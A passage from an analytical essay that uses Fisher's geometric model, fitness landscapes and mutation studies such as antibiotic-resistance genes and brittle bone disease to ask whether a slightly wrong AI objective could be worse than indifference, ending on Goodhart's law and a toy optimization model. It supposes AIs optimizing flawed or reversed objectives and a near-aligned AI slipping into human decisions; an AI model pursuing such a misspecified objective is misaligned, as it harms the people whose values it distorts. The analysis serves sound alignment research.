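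Chance also changes the result very little. With 100 independent errors of typical size 0.05, about 95 percent of organisms end up with a fitness between 0.85 and 0.91. Even the unluckiest organism in a million keeps a fitness of about 0.8. In Tomasik's calculation, a one-in-a-million accident was enough to outweigh all the other cases. Independent small errors almost never add up to an accident like that, but a single fault that changes many things at once, such as a sign flip, could still cause one.

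### The chance that a change helps

Most organisms are some distance d from the best point. A mutation moves an organism a distance r in a random direction, and Fisher asked how likely the move is to bring it closer to that point.

With two traits, the organism sits on a circle centred on the best point, and a mutation helps if it ends inside the circle. Over a tiny step, the edge of the circle is almost straight, so about half of all directions lead inside. That fraction falls as the step gets longer, because the edge curves away. A step longer than 2d, the circle's diameter, always ends outside.

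The same reasoning works for any number of traits. If θ is the angle between the step and the direction pointing straight away from the best point, the new squared distance is

d² + r² + 2dr cos θ

The step therefore helps when cos θ is less than −r/2d. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular one, and cos θ roughly follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√n. This gives Fisher's formula, which Hwang, Park and Krug (2017), in *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model*, derive again by a different method:

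chance of helping ≈ 1 − Φ(r√n / 2d)

Φ(x) is the share of the standard normal distribution that lies below x. With 100 traits and d = 1, a step of 0.1 gives 1 − Φ(0.5), or 31 percent. A step of 0.4 gives 1 − Φ(2), or about 2 percent.

A change that is likely to do harm may do only a little. On average, a step of 0.4 adds 0.4² = 0.16 to the squared distance, which lowers the fitness of an organism at d = 1 from 0.61 to about 0.56. So although 98 percent of such steps make the organism worse, a typical one lowers its fitness by only about 8 percent. Similarly, almost every random change to a good objective could make it worse without most of them being disastrous.

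### The cost of having many traits

More traits make a random improvement less likely, because a step that improves some traits will probably disturb others. Biologists call this the cost of complexity. Fisher's formula gives these chances at d = 1:

| Number of traits | Step of 0.1 | Step of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40% | 16% |
| 100 | 31% | 2% |
| 400 | 16% | 0.003% |

Having many traits can also make it harder to stay near the best point. If every trait has an error of size s, the typical distance from the best point is s√n, so the tolerable error per trait shrinks as 1/√n. An error of 0.05 in each of 10,000 traits does as much damage as an error of 0.5 in each of 100 traits, and either leaves almost no fitness. This is the model's best support for the cliff view. If human values have thousands of separate parts and training gets every part slightly wrong, the slope may be so steep that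 it is hard to tell from a cliff.

That result depends on each new trait bringing its own error. Hwang and colleagues contrast this assumption with one closer to Fisher's original, in which a mutation has the same total length however many traits it affects. The loss at the best point is then r²/2, regardless of the number of traits. They note that the data seem to support Fisher's version less. Nobody has measured whether a longer list of values gives an AI more total error or spreads the same amount more thinly.

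It is also hard to say what counts as a separate trait. In *Gene-level complexity explains genome-wide variation in the distribution of fitness effects*, Yıldırım and James (2026) tested the cost of complexity in mice, fruit flies and yeast. They estimated how strongly natural selection acts against changes to each gene, grouped similar genes, and estimated how harmful new mutations in each group tend to be. Highly active genes with many connections to other genes probably affect more traits. Among these genes, harmful mutations had larger and more uniform effects where selection against changes was stronger, roughly as Fisher's model predicts. The model fitted comparisons between whole species less well.

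One possible explanation is that a mutation may change many traits together, so it has far fewer independent effects than the organism has traits. Errors in an AI's objective might do the same. Suppose one flaw in the training data shifts all 100 values by the same random amount, again with a typical size of 0.05. The average loss in log fitness is still 0.125, but the results vary much more. Half of the cases lose less than 6 percent of their fitness, while the worst 5 percent lose more than 38 percent, compared with 14 percent when the errors are independent. In the worst one in a million cases, fitness falls to about 0.05 or lower. The worst case therefore matters much more when errors have a common cause.

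### No ring of bad outcomes

*Quantifying Organismal Complexity using a Population Genetic Approach* (Tenaillon et al., 2007) describes Fisher's model as one in which fitness only falls as an organism moves away from the best point. If AI outcomes follow the same pattern, every outcome closer to the best point than a paperclip universe is better than a paperclip universe. Near misses could be worse than indifference only if the best point were surrounded by a ring where outcomes were worse than they were further out, which Fisher's model rules out.

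This is not evidence against the dip, because the model assumes there isn't one. A different formula could include a ring. Fisher's model is useful for working out how quickly things get worse when there is no ring, and what would have to change to produce one.

Changing how traits combine doesn't produce one by itself. In *Weakest link epistasis and the geometry of genetic load*, Labourel, Bansept and McCandlish study organisms whose fitness depends entirely on their worst trait. They score each trait from 0 to 1 by the fitness the organism would have if all its other traits were perfect, and set overall fitness equal to the lowest score.

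The rule penalizes errors spread over many traits less than Fisher's does, although it sounds harsher. The table compares four ways of combining 100 trait scores. Each trait's score is exp(−z²/2), and its shortfall is 1 minus that score.

| Rule for combining traits | Errors of 0.05 in every trait | Errors of 0.5 in every trait | One trait at zero, the rest perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the scores (Fisher) | 0.88 | 0.000004 | 0 |
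| Take the lowest score | 0.99 | about 0.4 | 0 |
| Subtract every shortfall from 1 | 0.88 | about −10 | 0 |
| Average the scores | 0.999 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

Errors of 0.05 do little damage under all four rules, but three of the rules give zero when one trait fails completely. So a person can believe that losing any one value would make the future worthless and still expect small errors to do little damage. Averaging is the only rule of the four under which losing one value does little damage.

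Labourel and colleagues compared the rules in a different way, by calculating the genetic load. This is how far a population's average fitness stays below the maximum after a long period in which mutation adds errors and selection removes them. With n traits and an effective population of N, the load under the weakest-link rule is

n / (n + N)

when mutation has no special bias toward bad traits. For 100 traits and a population of 9,900, the load is 1 percent. The rule that subtracts every shortfall has the same load, as does a version of Fisher's model in which fitness falls in a straight line with distance. Under all three rules, halving every shortfall also halves the total shortfall. The number of possible organisms at each level of fitness then grows in the same way, and selection responds only to fitness.

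The equal loads are less relevant to AI than the table is, because a population reaches its load while selection keeps removing bad mutations, whereas the slightly misaligned AI in question is one that nobody can correct.

### Smooth and rugged landscapes

Fisher's landscape is a single smooth hill. Other models start with genes instead of traits, and they can be much rougher.

The gentlest of them is the additive landscape, in which each position in a gene contributes separately to fitness. Biologists call it Mount Fuji because it has one peak, which an organism can reach from anywhere by climbing. Kinney found in *Mount Fuji's stubby peak* that this peak is broad and rounded. The number of sequences grows very quickly as fitness falls just below the maximum, both in simulations and in additive models fitted to data from a stretch of bacterial DNA and a small piece of protein. The protein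 model covers 55 positions with 20 possible building blocks at each, so the single best sequence has 1,045 neighbours one change away and more than half a million two changes away.

The House-of-Cards model, which Parks and colleagues also describe, is at the other extreme. It assigns every genotype a random fitness unrelated to its neighbours' fitness. One small change is then as damaging, on average, as rewriting the whole genome, which makes this model the biological version of the cliff.

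The NK model covers the range between these extremes. Fitness is the average of N contributions, one for each gene, and each contribution depends on that gene and K others. Changing one gene gives new random values to about K + 1 contributions. With 100 genes, one change replaces about 5 percent of the contributions if K = 4 and all of them if K = 99. If human values work like this, their fragility depends less on how many values there are than on how many change in worth when one is wrong.

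Even in these models, fitness doesn't dip below that of a random genome on average, because a change that replaces a good contribution with a random one only moves fitness toward that level. For near misses to be worse than random, something has to push them toward bad outcomes.

A landscape that is smooth for traits can also be rugged for genes. Suppose a soup needs one more spoonful of salt, and two cooks each have a spoonful ready. The soup is perfect if exactly one of them adds salt, too bland if neither does, and too salty if both do. There is one best level of salt but two best combinations of actions, and switching from one combination to the other one action at a time makes the soup worse along the way. If the soup needs five spoonfuls and there are ten cooks, 252 of the 1,024 combinations make it perfect, and changing any one cook's action in any of them would make it worse.

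Hwang and colleagues studied the same effect with random mutations that an organism either has or lacks. They found that the number of peaks generally grows exponentially with the number of mutations, even when the organism has only one trait. The effect is much rarer for a single pair of mutations. With 100 traits, steps of 0.1 and a distance of 1, their formulas imply that in about 6 percent of pairs, one mutation is helpful or harmful depending on whether the other is present. Each mutation has this effect on the other in only about 0.1 percent of pairs.

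Ruggedness makes errors harder to repair, because two errors can partly cancel out. An AI might care too much about people's comfort and also overestimate how much hardship they can take. Fixing only one of these mistakes could make its behaviour worse. But ruggedness doesn't make small errors more harmful in Fisher's model, where fitness depends only on the distance from the best traits.

Measurements of mutations may not show which of these landscapes is right. *Universal Features of Fitness Landscapes Across Fitness Landscape Models* (Lifschytz, 2025) simulated evolution in Fisher's model, the NK model and a rugged model from physics. All three produced similar patterns of harmful and helpful mutations, so finding that pattern in real organisms is weak evidence for the smooth hill in Fisher's model.

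### Random changes to a language model

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) also made small random changes to an AI system, though for a different purpose. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, they trained a language model to solve small Sudoku grids and arithmetic puzzles, saving copies at several stages of training. They added random noise to each copy's weights 300 times at each of several noise levels, and tested the results on 800 problems.

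Before training, larger changes made the scores vary more but hardly affected the average. After 100 rounds of training, larger changes consistently lowered the scores, and after 500 rounds even more reliably. Many altered copies beat the original early in training, but later almost none did unless the changes were very small.

Fisher's formula predicts this pattern. When a model is far from its best form, d is large, and a random step has nearly an even chance of helping. As training brings the model closer, d shrinks and the same step becomes too big to help as often. The researchers also found that altered copies can be informative even when all of them are worse than the original. Their training method combines the random changes, giving more weight to those that did less harm. This cancels much of the noise, and the combined change improves the model.

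The resemblance lends some support to the geometric argument, but the experiment changed a model's weights and measured how well it solved puzzles. It doesn't show how a similar change would affect a powerful AI's objectives or the world it would create.

### What has to be true of AI

To apply Fisher's model to near misses, we treat each thing people value as a trait and the value of the future as fitness. This relies on several assumptions that are more likely to hold for organisms than for AI.

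Unlike fitness, the value of a future can fall below zero. Labourel and colleagues count an organism as unable to live and leave it out when the rule that subtracts every shortfall gives it a score of −10. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) considers a measure with no lower limit, in which an AI program's usefulness to people is the logarithm of its reproductive fitness. A single program with zero fitness then makes the total usefulness infinitely negative. If the value of the future were ln w instead of w, errors of 0.5 in 100 traits would give it a value of −12.5 instead of almost zero.

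Removing the floor on value makes distant outcomes much worse, but outcomes near the best point are still better than those further away. A world full of torment would be further from the ideal than a world full of paperclips. A near miss would be worse than indifference only if a small error in the objective could move the world as far from the ideal as torment.

The model also assumes that errors have no preferred direction. Random steps partly cancel, so an organism that starts at the best point and takes 100 steps of 0.05 typically ends up only 0.5 away, with a fitness of 0.88. If all 100 steps point the same way, the distance is 5 and almost no fitness remains. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes variance, the part of an AI's error that changes from one attempt to the next, from bias, the part that stays the same. It counts a badly specified training objective as bias,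 and warns that this kind of error could become the main one as more capable models make fewer other mistakes. A model of random steps does not describe an AI that always errs in the same direction well.

The most important assumption is that a small change in an AI's objective changes the outcome it prefers only slightly. A mutation changes an organism's traits directly, but a change to an AI's objective affects the outcome indirectly, by changing what the AI searches for.

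In one case the comparison is exact. Suppose people value a world at −|z|²/2, which is highest when every z is zero, and an AI's objective has the same shape but with its peak moved by a small error e:

U = −|z − e|²/2

The AI then brings about the world where z = e. That world is worth |e|²/2 less than the best one, the same loss as in Fisher's model. A more powerful AI would reach that point more precisely but go no further, so greater power wouldn't make the error more harmful.

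Reversing the sign of the objective gives +|z|²/2, which has no peak. The AI then pushes the world as far from the ideal as it can, and a more powerful AI pushes it further. *when is unlimited optimization catastrophic* looks for conditions under which an AI could pass a test of how similar its values are to ours and still be catastrophic.

Small changes other than a sign flip can also move the preferred outcome a long way. The AI that adds joy and variety with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 would switch from all joy to all variety if the two weights changed places.

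## Measured effects of mutations: when an altered gene does more harm than a missing one

Fisher's model rules out a ring of outcomes worse than indifference, but it takes experiments to find out whether living things have one, and geneticists have run many.

### Small changes to whole organisms

Sanjuán and colleagues (2004), in *The Distribution of Fitness Effects Caused by Single-Nucleotide Substitutions*, made 91 versions of vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock, each with one changed letter in its genetic code. Some of the changes were random, and others copied mutations that earlier studies had reported. The researchers then measured each mutant's fitness in competition experiments.

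Up to 40 percent of the random mutations were lethal. Those that harmed the virus without killing it lowered its fitness by 19 percent on average, but the typical loss was smaller because a few severe cases raised the average. More mutations were helpful than the researchers had expected, but a helpful random mutation raised fitness by only about 1 percent.

Other RNA viruses are about as sensitive. *The Fitness Effects of Random Mutations in Single-Stranded DNA and RNA Bacteriophages* gives almost the same figures for a virus that infects tobacco plants, and puts the lethal share for such viruses in general at a third or more. In the livestock virus, the changes that weren't lethal cost 13 percent on average, counting the neutral and helpful ones, so the average cost of any random change was

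0.40 × 100% + 0.60 × 13% ≈ 48%

Deaths make up more than four-fifths of that total. The average is therefore a poor measure of a typical change, which either kills the virus or does it modest harm.

Bacteria have far more genes and tolerate damage better. Couce, Limdi and colleagues (2024), in *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, used strains from an experiment in which twelve populations of *E. coli* have grown in the same low-sugar medium for more than 75,000 generations. They inserted short pieces of DNA at over 100,000 places and disrupted more than 78 percent of the genes. An insertion usually stops a gene from working, so most of these mutants carried null alleles. Most of the mutants had a fitness within 2 or 3 percent of normal.

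Some losses were much worse. In the original strain, 557 genes were essential, meaning that a mutant without one of them either died or did so badly that the researchers couldn't tell it from a dead one. After 50,000 generations, 97 of those genes had become dispensable in at least one population, and 77 dispensable genes had become essential. The harm from losing a gene, the genetic counterpart of indifference, therefore depends on the rest of the organism.

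### More to lose

A mutation can also cost more in a fitter organism. When yeast researchers put the same 91 mutations into strains of different fitness, the average harm was greater in the fitter strains. Reddy and Desai (2021), in *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait*, trace this to interactions between genes. They write fitness, y, as an average ȳ plus a contribution from each gene, each pair of genes, each group of three, and so on:

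y = ȳ + f₁x₁ + f₂x₂ + … + f₁₂x₁x₂ + …

Each x is +1 or −1, depending on which of two versions of a gene the organism has, and each f sets the size of a term. A mutation in gene 1 changes the sign of x₁ and of every term that contains it, so fitness changes by −2 times the original sum of those terms. In an unusually fit organism most of the terms are positive, so reversing some of them will probably do harm, and the harm increases with the organism's fitness.

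For example, if the terms containing gene 1 supply 5 percent of an organism's advantage over the average, the mutation removes 10 percent of that advantage. A fitter organism loses more but still ends up ahead of a less fit one with the same mutation. The mutation reverses the whole advantage, as a sign flip would, only if gene 1 appears in every term.

Couce and colleagues did not find the same pattern in bacteria. Fitness rose by more than 70 percent over the experiment, but the average cost of an insertion showed no consistent trend. They suggest the difference may come from how the strains arose. The yeast strains were crosses between two distant relatives, while the bacteria had adapted to the test conditions. So better-adapted organisms are not always more fragile, and there is no reason to assume a general rule of this kind for objectives.

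### Altered against missing

Like the coronavirus scan, the other virus experiments can't show whether an altered gene is worse than a missing one, because losing the gene kills the virus and an altered gene can't reduce fitness any further. The bacterial experiment tested mostly null alleles. The useful comparison is between an altered gene and a null allele of the same gene, in an organism that can survive with either.

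A little algebra shows what such a comparison measures. Let b be the benefit of a working gene in the current conditions, f the share of the gene's job that the altered version still does, and c any harm the altered version does that has nothing to do with the job. Then

fitness with altered gene − fitness with null allele = f × b − c

The altered gene is worse than no gene when c is greater than f × b. If the gene is valuable and the change leaves most of its function intact, the harm from side effects would have to be nearly as large as the gene's whole benefit. If the gene is useless in the current conditions, b is zero and any harmful side effect makes the altered gene worse than no gene.

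A group at Johns Hopkins University has measured c by making b zero. They call this harm a collateral fitness effect, and distinguish it from a primary fitness effect, which comes from a change in how well the gene performs its function.

### A resistance gene with nothing to resist

TEM-1 is a gene that lets *E. coli* survive penicillin-like antibiotics, and the bacterium has no use for it when no antibiotic is present. In *Collateral fitness effects of mutations* (2020), Mehlhoff, Stearns and colleagues made missense mutations throughout TEM-1, each swapping one of the protein's building blocks (amino acids) for another. They grew the mutants together without antibiotic and measured which became more or less common. At least 42 percent of these mutations were harmful.

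Each of those mutants did worse than a bacterium with the intact gene, which suggests that it also did worse than a bacterium without the gene. If making the intact protein uses some energy, a bacterium without the gene would grow slightly faster than one with the intact version, and the mutants would be even further behind the bacterium without the gene.

The 42 percent figure depends on how harmful mutations are counted. A strict count includes a mutation only if its harm is statistically clear in each of two separate runs, and it gives 21.6 percent for TEM-1. The 42 percent figure is an estimate for the whole gene, made without identifying every harmful mutation. The researchers assume that no mutation helps, so any apparent benefit must be measurement error, and that errors are as likely to be negative as positive. They then subtract a mirror image of the apparent benefits from the apparent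 harms and count what remains below −1 percent. This estimate includes many small effects that are too weak to confirm one at a time.

Mehlhoff and Ostermeier (2023), in *Genes Vary Greatly in Their Propensity for Collateral Fitness Effects of Mutations*, repeated the experiment with three more resistance genes. They first checked that making the intact proteins did little or no harm to the bacteria, and dropped a fourth gene because making its protein was harmful. Each mixed population grew for about ten generations.

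| Gene | Missense mutations clearly harmful in both runs | Estimated share that slow growth by more than 1% |
|---|---|---|
| TEM-1 | 21.6% | 42% |
| aadB | 3.8% | 20% |
| CAT-I | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| NDM-1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The share differs between genes by a factor of about 100 or more, and a gene's function is a poor guide to its share. TEM-1 and NDM-1 evolved separately, but both disable penicillin-like antibiotics, and the bacterium sends both proteins to the compartment just inside its outer membrane. They are still at opposite ends of the table.

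Most of the harmful mutations slow growth only slightly. The clearly harmful aadB mutations slowed it by 2.9 percent on average, and half of them slowed it by about 2 percent or less. In the time an intact strain takes to double ten times, a strain that grows 2 percent slower ends up with 13 percent fewer cells. A few mutations are far worse. Two changes to NDM-1 slowed growth by about 70 percent, which would leave the mutant outnumbered 128 to 1 after the same time.

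Mehlhoff and Ostermeier also grew some of the mutants separately to check the results. Seven of eight harmful CAT-I mutations were harmful again, but only four of seven aadB mutations were. The measured rates for individual mutations are therefore less certain than the difference between genes.

### Bacteria that broke the gene

The two worst NDM-1 mutants provided an accidental test of an altered gene against a null allele. Their growth was irregular because in some cells a mobile piece of DNA had jumped into the mutant gene and stopped it from making any protein. Those cells no longer suffered the mutation's effects, so they outgrew the cells that still made the altered protein and were a significant fraction of the culture by the tenth generation.

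Both of the mutations that slow growth by about 70 percent replace the amino acid cysteine at position 26. One of them replaces it with serine, which differs from cysteine by a single atom. Replacing it with alanine or leucine, which are less similar to cysteine, has no measurable effect on growth. At position 202 in CAT-I, one substitution is harmless, while another with the same electric charge slows growth by 38 percent. All of these mutations are near misses when judged by design distance, but that distance does not predict how much harm they do.

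The location of a change is a better guide to how much harm it does. Mehlhoff and Ostermeier found no significant collateral harm, in any of the three genes, from changes to the key amino acids in the active site, the small region where an enzyme does its chemical work. Such a change can stop the enzyme from working, but the inert protein it leaves doesn't interfere with the rest of the cell, so the bacterium is about as well off as with a null allele. The worst changes to NDM-1 were at the place where the cell processes the protein for export. Several of the worst changes to CAT-I created a new starting point within the gene, so the cell made shortened proteins as well as full-length ones.

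Some harmful mutations left the gene's function intact. One change to NDM-1 slowed growth by 23 percent and one to aadB by 32 percent, but both left the bacteria as resistant to antibiotics as before. On laboratory plates, the aadB mutant even needed kanamycin, an antibiotic that normally kills bacteria, in order to grow. It grew at concentrations as high as 256 micrograms per millilitre, but not at 32 or below, or without the drug. The researchers suggest that kanamycin might hold the altered enzyme in shape, or might trigger a response that protects the cell from the enzyme.

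That mutant also illustrates the formula. The altered gene is much better than a null allele when there is enough kanamycin to kill an unprotected bacterium, because b is then very large, but much worse when there is no kanamycin, because b is then zero.

### How an altered protein does damage

A protein is a long chain that has to fold into a particular shape, and most mutations make the folded shape less stable. All 29 harmful TEM-1 mutants that the Johns Hopkins group examined closely formed clumps of protein. These clumps may poison the cell, but clumping can't account for all the harm in the other three genes, where some mutants did harm without extra clumping and some clumped without doing harm.

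Goff, Tsou and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Environmental and mutational modulation of collateral fitness effects informs their mechanisms* by growing the TEM-1 mutants in conditions that should change how much of the protein clumps. Bacteria make protein more slowly when they are cooler or have poorer food, which gives each protein chain a better chance to fold before it meets another.

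| Conditions | TEM-1 missense mutations clearly harmful |
|---|---|
| 30 °C, rich food | 3.7% |
| 37 °C, poor food | 6.3% |
| 37 °C, rich food | 21.4% |
| 42 °C, rich food | 32.0% |

More mutations were harmful when the bacteria grew faster. But many individual mutations became less harmful at 42 °C, and in many mutants the harm fell without any reduction in clumping. Goff and colleagues propose that an unstable protein exposes normally hidden parts, which stick to things they shouldn't. The parts that harm the cell may differ from those that cause clumping.

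Studies disagree about whether misfolded proteins harm cells. In *Misfolded proteins impose a dosage dependent fitness cost*, yeast cells made equal amounts of folded or misfolded versions of a fluorescent protein they have no use for. The misfolded versions slowed growth by up to 3.2 percent while making up less than 0.1 percent of the cell's protein. *Mutation-induced filaments of folded proteins are inert and non-toxic* reports that clumping and misfolding versions of another protein did not slow yeast growth. *Collateral fitness effects of mutation are not commonly caused by protein misfolding* combines about 2,000 variants of a fluorescent protein with seven other data sets and finds no link between a variant's predicted instability and its collateral harm. Goff and colleagues found a moderate link in one part of TEM-1, so instability may matter in some proteins and not in others.

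A protein may also do harm by working properly in the wrong setting. Kinases are enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins, which often switches those proteins on or off. *The fitness cost of spurious phosphorylation* compares 44 kinases and parts of kinases, introduced into yeast, with disabled versions of the same proteins. In 25 of the 44 cases, the working version did more harm than the disabled one in at least one of 41 growing conditions. The cell used as many resources to make the disabled versions, so the extra harm came from what the working kinases did and not from the burden of making them. Those two causes are hard to separate in other experiments. However, this experiment added foreign proteins to yeast and did not test small changes to a yeast gene.

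### Brittle bones

Osteogenesis imperfecta, or brittle bone disease, is stronger evidence than the antibiotic experiments that an altered gene can be worse than a missing one. The body badly needs the protein involved, whereas the bacteria in those experiments could not benefit from the gene.

That protein is type I collagen, the main structural protein of bone. Each molecule is made of three chains wound together, two called α1 and one called α2, and a different gene encodes each kind. *Genotype–Phenotype Association Analysis Reveals New Pathogenic Factors for Osteogenesis Imperfecta Disease* attributes 85 to 90 percent of osteogenesis imperfecta cases to these two genes. The disease ranges from a mild form to one that kills around birth.

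People inherit two copies of each gene. If one copy of the α1 gene is a null allele, the body makes about half the usual amount of collagen, all of it normal, because the other copy still works. According to *Current Overview of Osteogenesis Imperfecta*, this causes the mildest form of the disease.

One copy of the α1 gene may instead contain a small error. Every third amino acid along the chain is glycine, the only one small enough to fit in the center, where the three chains meet. If a mutation replaces a glycine with a bulkier amino acid, the chains twist together more slowly. *Update on the Genetics of Osteogenesis Imperfecta* explains that this leaves them exposed for longer to enzymes that modify them. The result can be severe disease or death, even though only one amino acid in a very long chain has changed and the other copy of the gene is healthy.

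Part of the reason is arithmetic. Half of the α1 chains are now altered. Each molecule takes two, so the chance that both are normal is ½ × ½, or one in four. The other three-quarters of the molecules contain at least one altered chain:

1 − (½)² = ¾

The null allele leaves the body with half the normal amount of collagen. The altered allele leaves it with a quarter, mixed with three times as much faulty collagen. Geneticists call a mutation dominant-negative when the altered product also disables the normal one.

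The α2 gene supplies only one chain per molecule, so an altered copy affects half the molecules. Consistent with this, most substitutions in α2 chains are not lethal. But severity also depends on where the substitution occurs. *Osteogenesis Imperfecta*, a study of patients in the Russian republic of Bashkortostan, notes that α1 substitutions are especially deadly in two regions where collagen binds other molecules, and that even the α2 chain has eight clusters of lethal positions. *Pathogenic mechanisms of osteogenesis imperfecta, evidence for classification* states that nobody can yet predict from the mechanism how severe a given glycine substitution will be.

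Cells have a safeguard that makes some of these errors less harmful. Before a cell makes a protein, it copies the gene into a messenger molecule, and it usually destroys messengers that contain a premature stop signal. *Molecular Basis of Pathogenic Variants in the Fibrillar Collagens* reports that this makes collagen disease milder, because the cell makes no chain from the faulty messenger instead of a shortened one. When the stop signal is near the end of the gene, the messenger can survive, and the cell makes an altered chain. The same source reports a similar contrast in type II collagen, where a null allele typically causes Stickler syndrome while an altered chain can cause a severe disorder of skeletal growth.

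Some proposed treatments follow the same logic. A review of gene editing, *CRISPR‐Cas9 and precision editing technologies linking functional genomics to clinical translation*, suggests that when a mutation makes a protein overactive, knocking out the altered copy of the gene may sometimes make more sense than adding more of the normal one.

### Proteins with more parts

When one copy of a gene is faulty, protein groups with more members are less likely to be entirely normal. The tumour suppressor p53, which helps to prevent cancer, works as a group of four identical proteins. *Uncovering disease mechanisms through network biology* cites its gene as an example in which a single faulty copy may produce groups that mix working and broken proteins. If altered and normal proteins are equally common and join at random, only one group in sixteen is entirely normal.

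| Parts that the affected gene supplies | Normal output with one null allele | Normal output with one altered allele | Share containing an altered part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (α2 in collagen) | 50% | 50% | 1/2 |
| 2 (α1 in collagen) | 50% | 25% | 3/4 |
| 4 (p53) | 50% | about 6% | 15/16 |

These idealized figures assume that half the usual number of parts gives half the usual output, and that one altered part spoils the whole.

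They also assume that the altered part joins as easily as the normal one. If a fraction q of the parts that join are altered, the share of spoiled groups of four is 1 − (1 − q)⁴. When q is one half, the share is 15/16. If the altered part joins poorly and makes up only a tenth of the parts that join, the share falls to about a third. If it can't join at all, no groups are spoiled, and the effect is the same as that of a null allele.

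This produces the ring that Fisher's model lacks. A perfect protein does no harm, an altered protein that still joins its partners but doesn't work can do the most, and a protein too damaged to join does only as much harm as a missing one. The locations of real mutations fit this account. Hijikata, Tsuji and colleagues (2017), in *Decoding disease-causing mechanisms of missense mutations from supramolecular structures*, found that dominant-negative mutations tend to occur where a protein touches its partner proteins or DNA. Recessive mutations, which cause disease only when both copies of a gene are faulty, tend to occur in the protein's buried interior, where a change is likely to stop it from folding.

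### How common is it?

In *Proteome-scale prediction of molecular mechanisms underlying dominant genetic diseases* (2024), Badonyi and Marsh write that nearly all recessive disorders come from a loss of function. They write that many dominant disorders, where one faulty copy of the gene is enough, instead come from dominant-negative effects or from a gain of function, in which the altered protein does something new or too much.

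About 8 percent of the disease genes in one count involve some gain of function, but that figure is not an estimate of how often an altered gene is worse than a missing one. *Inherited burden for disease predisposition in diverse populations* classifies 3,895 genes, listing 3,588 as causing disease through loss of function, 146 through gain of function and 161 through both. The researchers found the gain-of-function genes by searching a database for that phrase and then checking the results by hand. They had no separate category for dominant-negative genes, which could therefore be among those counted as loss of function. *Actually, what is a gain-of-function mutation?* also warns that clinical databases apply the gain-of-function label inconsistently.

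In 29 of the 161 genes with both mechanisms, a single overactive copy causes disease, while loss of function causes disease only when both copies are affected. A person with one overactive copy of such a gene would be better off if that copy didn't work at all. For example, one overactive copy of *ORAI1* causes a muscle disease, but the immune deficiency associated with loss of function occurs only when both copies are faulty.

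Lists of disease genes can't show what share of all mutations do more harm than a missing gene, because doctors notice the mutations that make people ill. The bacterial experiments avoid this problem by testing nearly every possible substitution, but they cover only four genes, each tested under conditions where it was useless to the bacteria.

### From genes to objectives

An altered collagen gene keeps nearly all of its original sequence, yet it can be far more harmful than a null allele. This disproves one simple argument against the dip, that something almost right must be better than nothing because it keeps most of what was good. But the rates can't be carried over to AI. They range from 0.2 to 42 percent among four bacterial genes, and the same gene's rate can change almost ninefold with temperature. Nothing indicates where in that range, or outside it, errors in an AI's objective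 would fall.

The formula applies to AI objectives better than the measured numbers do. On the scale for AIs, b is 1, the difference between the world that the intended objective would bring about and the indifferent AI's world. For a near miss, f is the share of that good it still achieves, and c is the harm it does that an indifferent AI would not. On the slope view, a near miss keeps perhaps 0.9 of the good, so c must exceed 0.9 before indifference is better. On the cliff view, f is close to zero, so even a small c makes the near miss worse than indifference. Someone who thinks value is fragile therefore has more reason to worry about the dip, unless the error that destroys the good also removes the objective's connection with people.

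Mutations suggest which errors would keep that connection. A mutation in an enzyme's active site stops the enzyme working and usually leaves nothing harmful behind. An AI whose objective omits consciousness would be similar, since it might fill the universe with elaborate machinery that feels nothing. The harmful mutant proteins are the ones the cell still exports, folds or builds into larger structures. Their counterpart is an objective that still leads the AI to create minds or keep people alive after the part that made their lives good has failed. Tomasik's MisconfiguredMinds and the diamond-maker that removes people's limbs both fit this description.

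Dominant-negative mutations are a less exact match, because they do harm by interfering with a healthy copy, and a single AI in control of everything has no healthy copy beside it. The comparison fits better if a slightly misaligned AI shares the world with well-aligned AIs or working human institutions, which might let it take part in their decisions because it seems nearly right. They would be more likely to exclude an AI that plainly cared only about paperclips.

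Cells also destroy many faulty messengers before they can do any harm, a protection that an AI's makers might lack.

The largest difference is still that a powerful AI would search for the highest score on its altered objective. Experiments on proteins can't measure how much that search would add to c, or how often training would reverse a value in the objective instead of leaving it out.

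## What strong optimization does to a slightly wrong objective

An AI with a slightly wrong objective can produce a world much further from the intended one than the size of the error suggests, because it searches for whatever scores highest on that objective. Researchers have proved theorems about how much harm that search can do.

The effect is familiar from human institutions. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* opens with French officials in Hanoi who, fearing plague in 1902, paid rat catchers for every dead rat. Residents began breeding rats to collect the reward. Such cases fall under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth describes a university department that measures good research by counting publications. The count may encourage good work at first, but eventually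 the staff fill journals with variations on the same paper.

Goodhart's law predicts that a proxy objective will go wrong if it is optimized hard enough, but not whether the result will be better or worse than a universe of paperclips.

### Ten valued things

A small model shows how the answer depends on the kind of error. The model is new here and deliberately simple. Suppose people value ten things equally, and an AI produces amounts x₁ to x₁₀ of them within a limited budget:

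x₁² + x₂² + … + x₁₀² ≤ 1

Because the amounts are squared, producing twice as much of one thing uses four times as much of the budget. A negative x means the AI works against that thing, which also uses budget. An AI that only wants paperclips uses its whole budget on them and leaves all ten amounts at zero.

Suppose the AI's objective is a weighted sum of the ten amounts. It does best by producing each thing in proportion to its weight. With equal weights, it produces 1/√10, or about 0.32, of each thing, for a total of 3.16, the highest possible. If it gives one thing double weight, it produces 0.55 of that thing and 0.28 of each of the others. The total is then 3.05, or 96 percent of the highest possible.

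The table gives the results for other errors. In the middle column, the value of the world is the sum of the ten amounts. In the last column, it depends only on the smallest amount, so a world that lacks any one of the ten things is worth nothing.

| Error in the AI's objective | Value if the ten things add up | Value if only the weakest counts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One weight doubled | 0.96 | 0.88 |
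| One thing omitted | 0.95 | 0 |
| One thing reversed | 0.80 | −1 |
| Indifference to all ten | 0 | 0 |

If an outcome's value is the sum of the things people care about, a small weighting error, an omission and a reversal each do modest damage. If its value depends only on whichever of those things fares worst, the weighting error still does modest damage, but omitting one thing from the objective destroys nearly all the value, and reversing one leads to a worse outcome than a grossly misaligned objective would.

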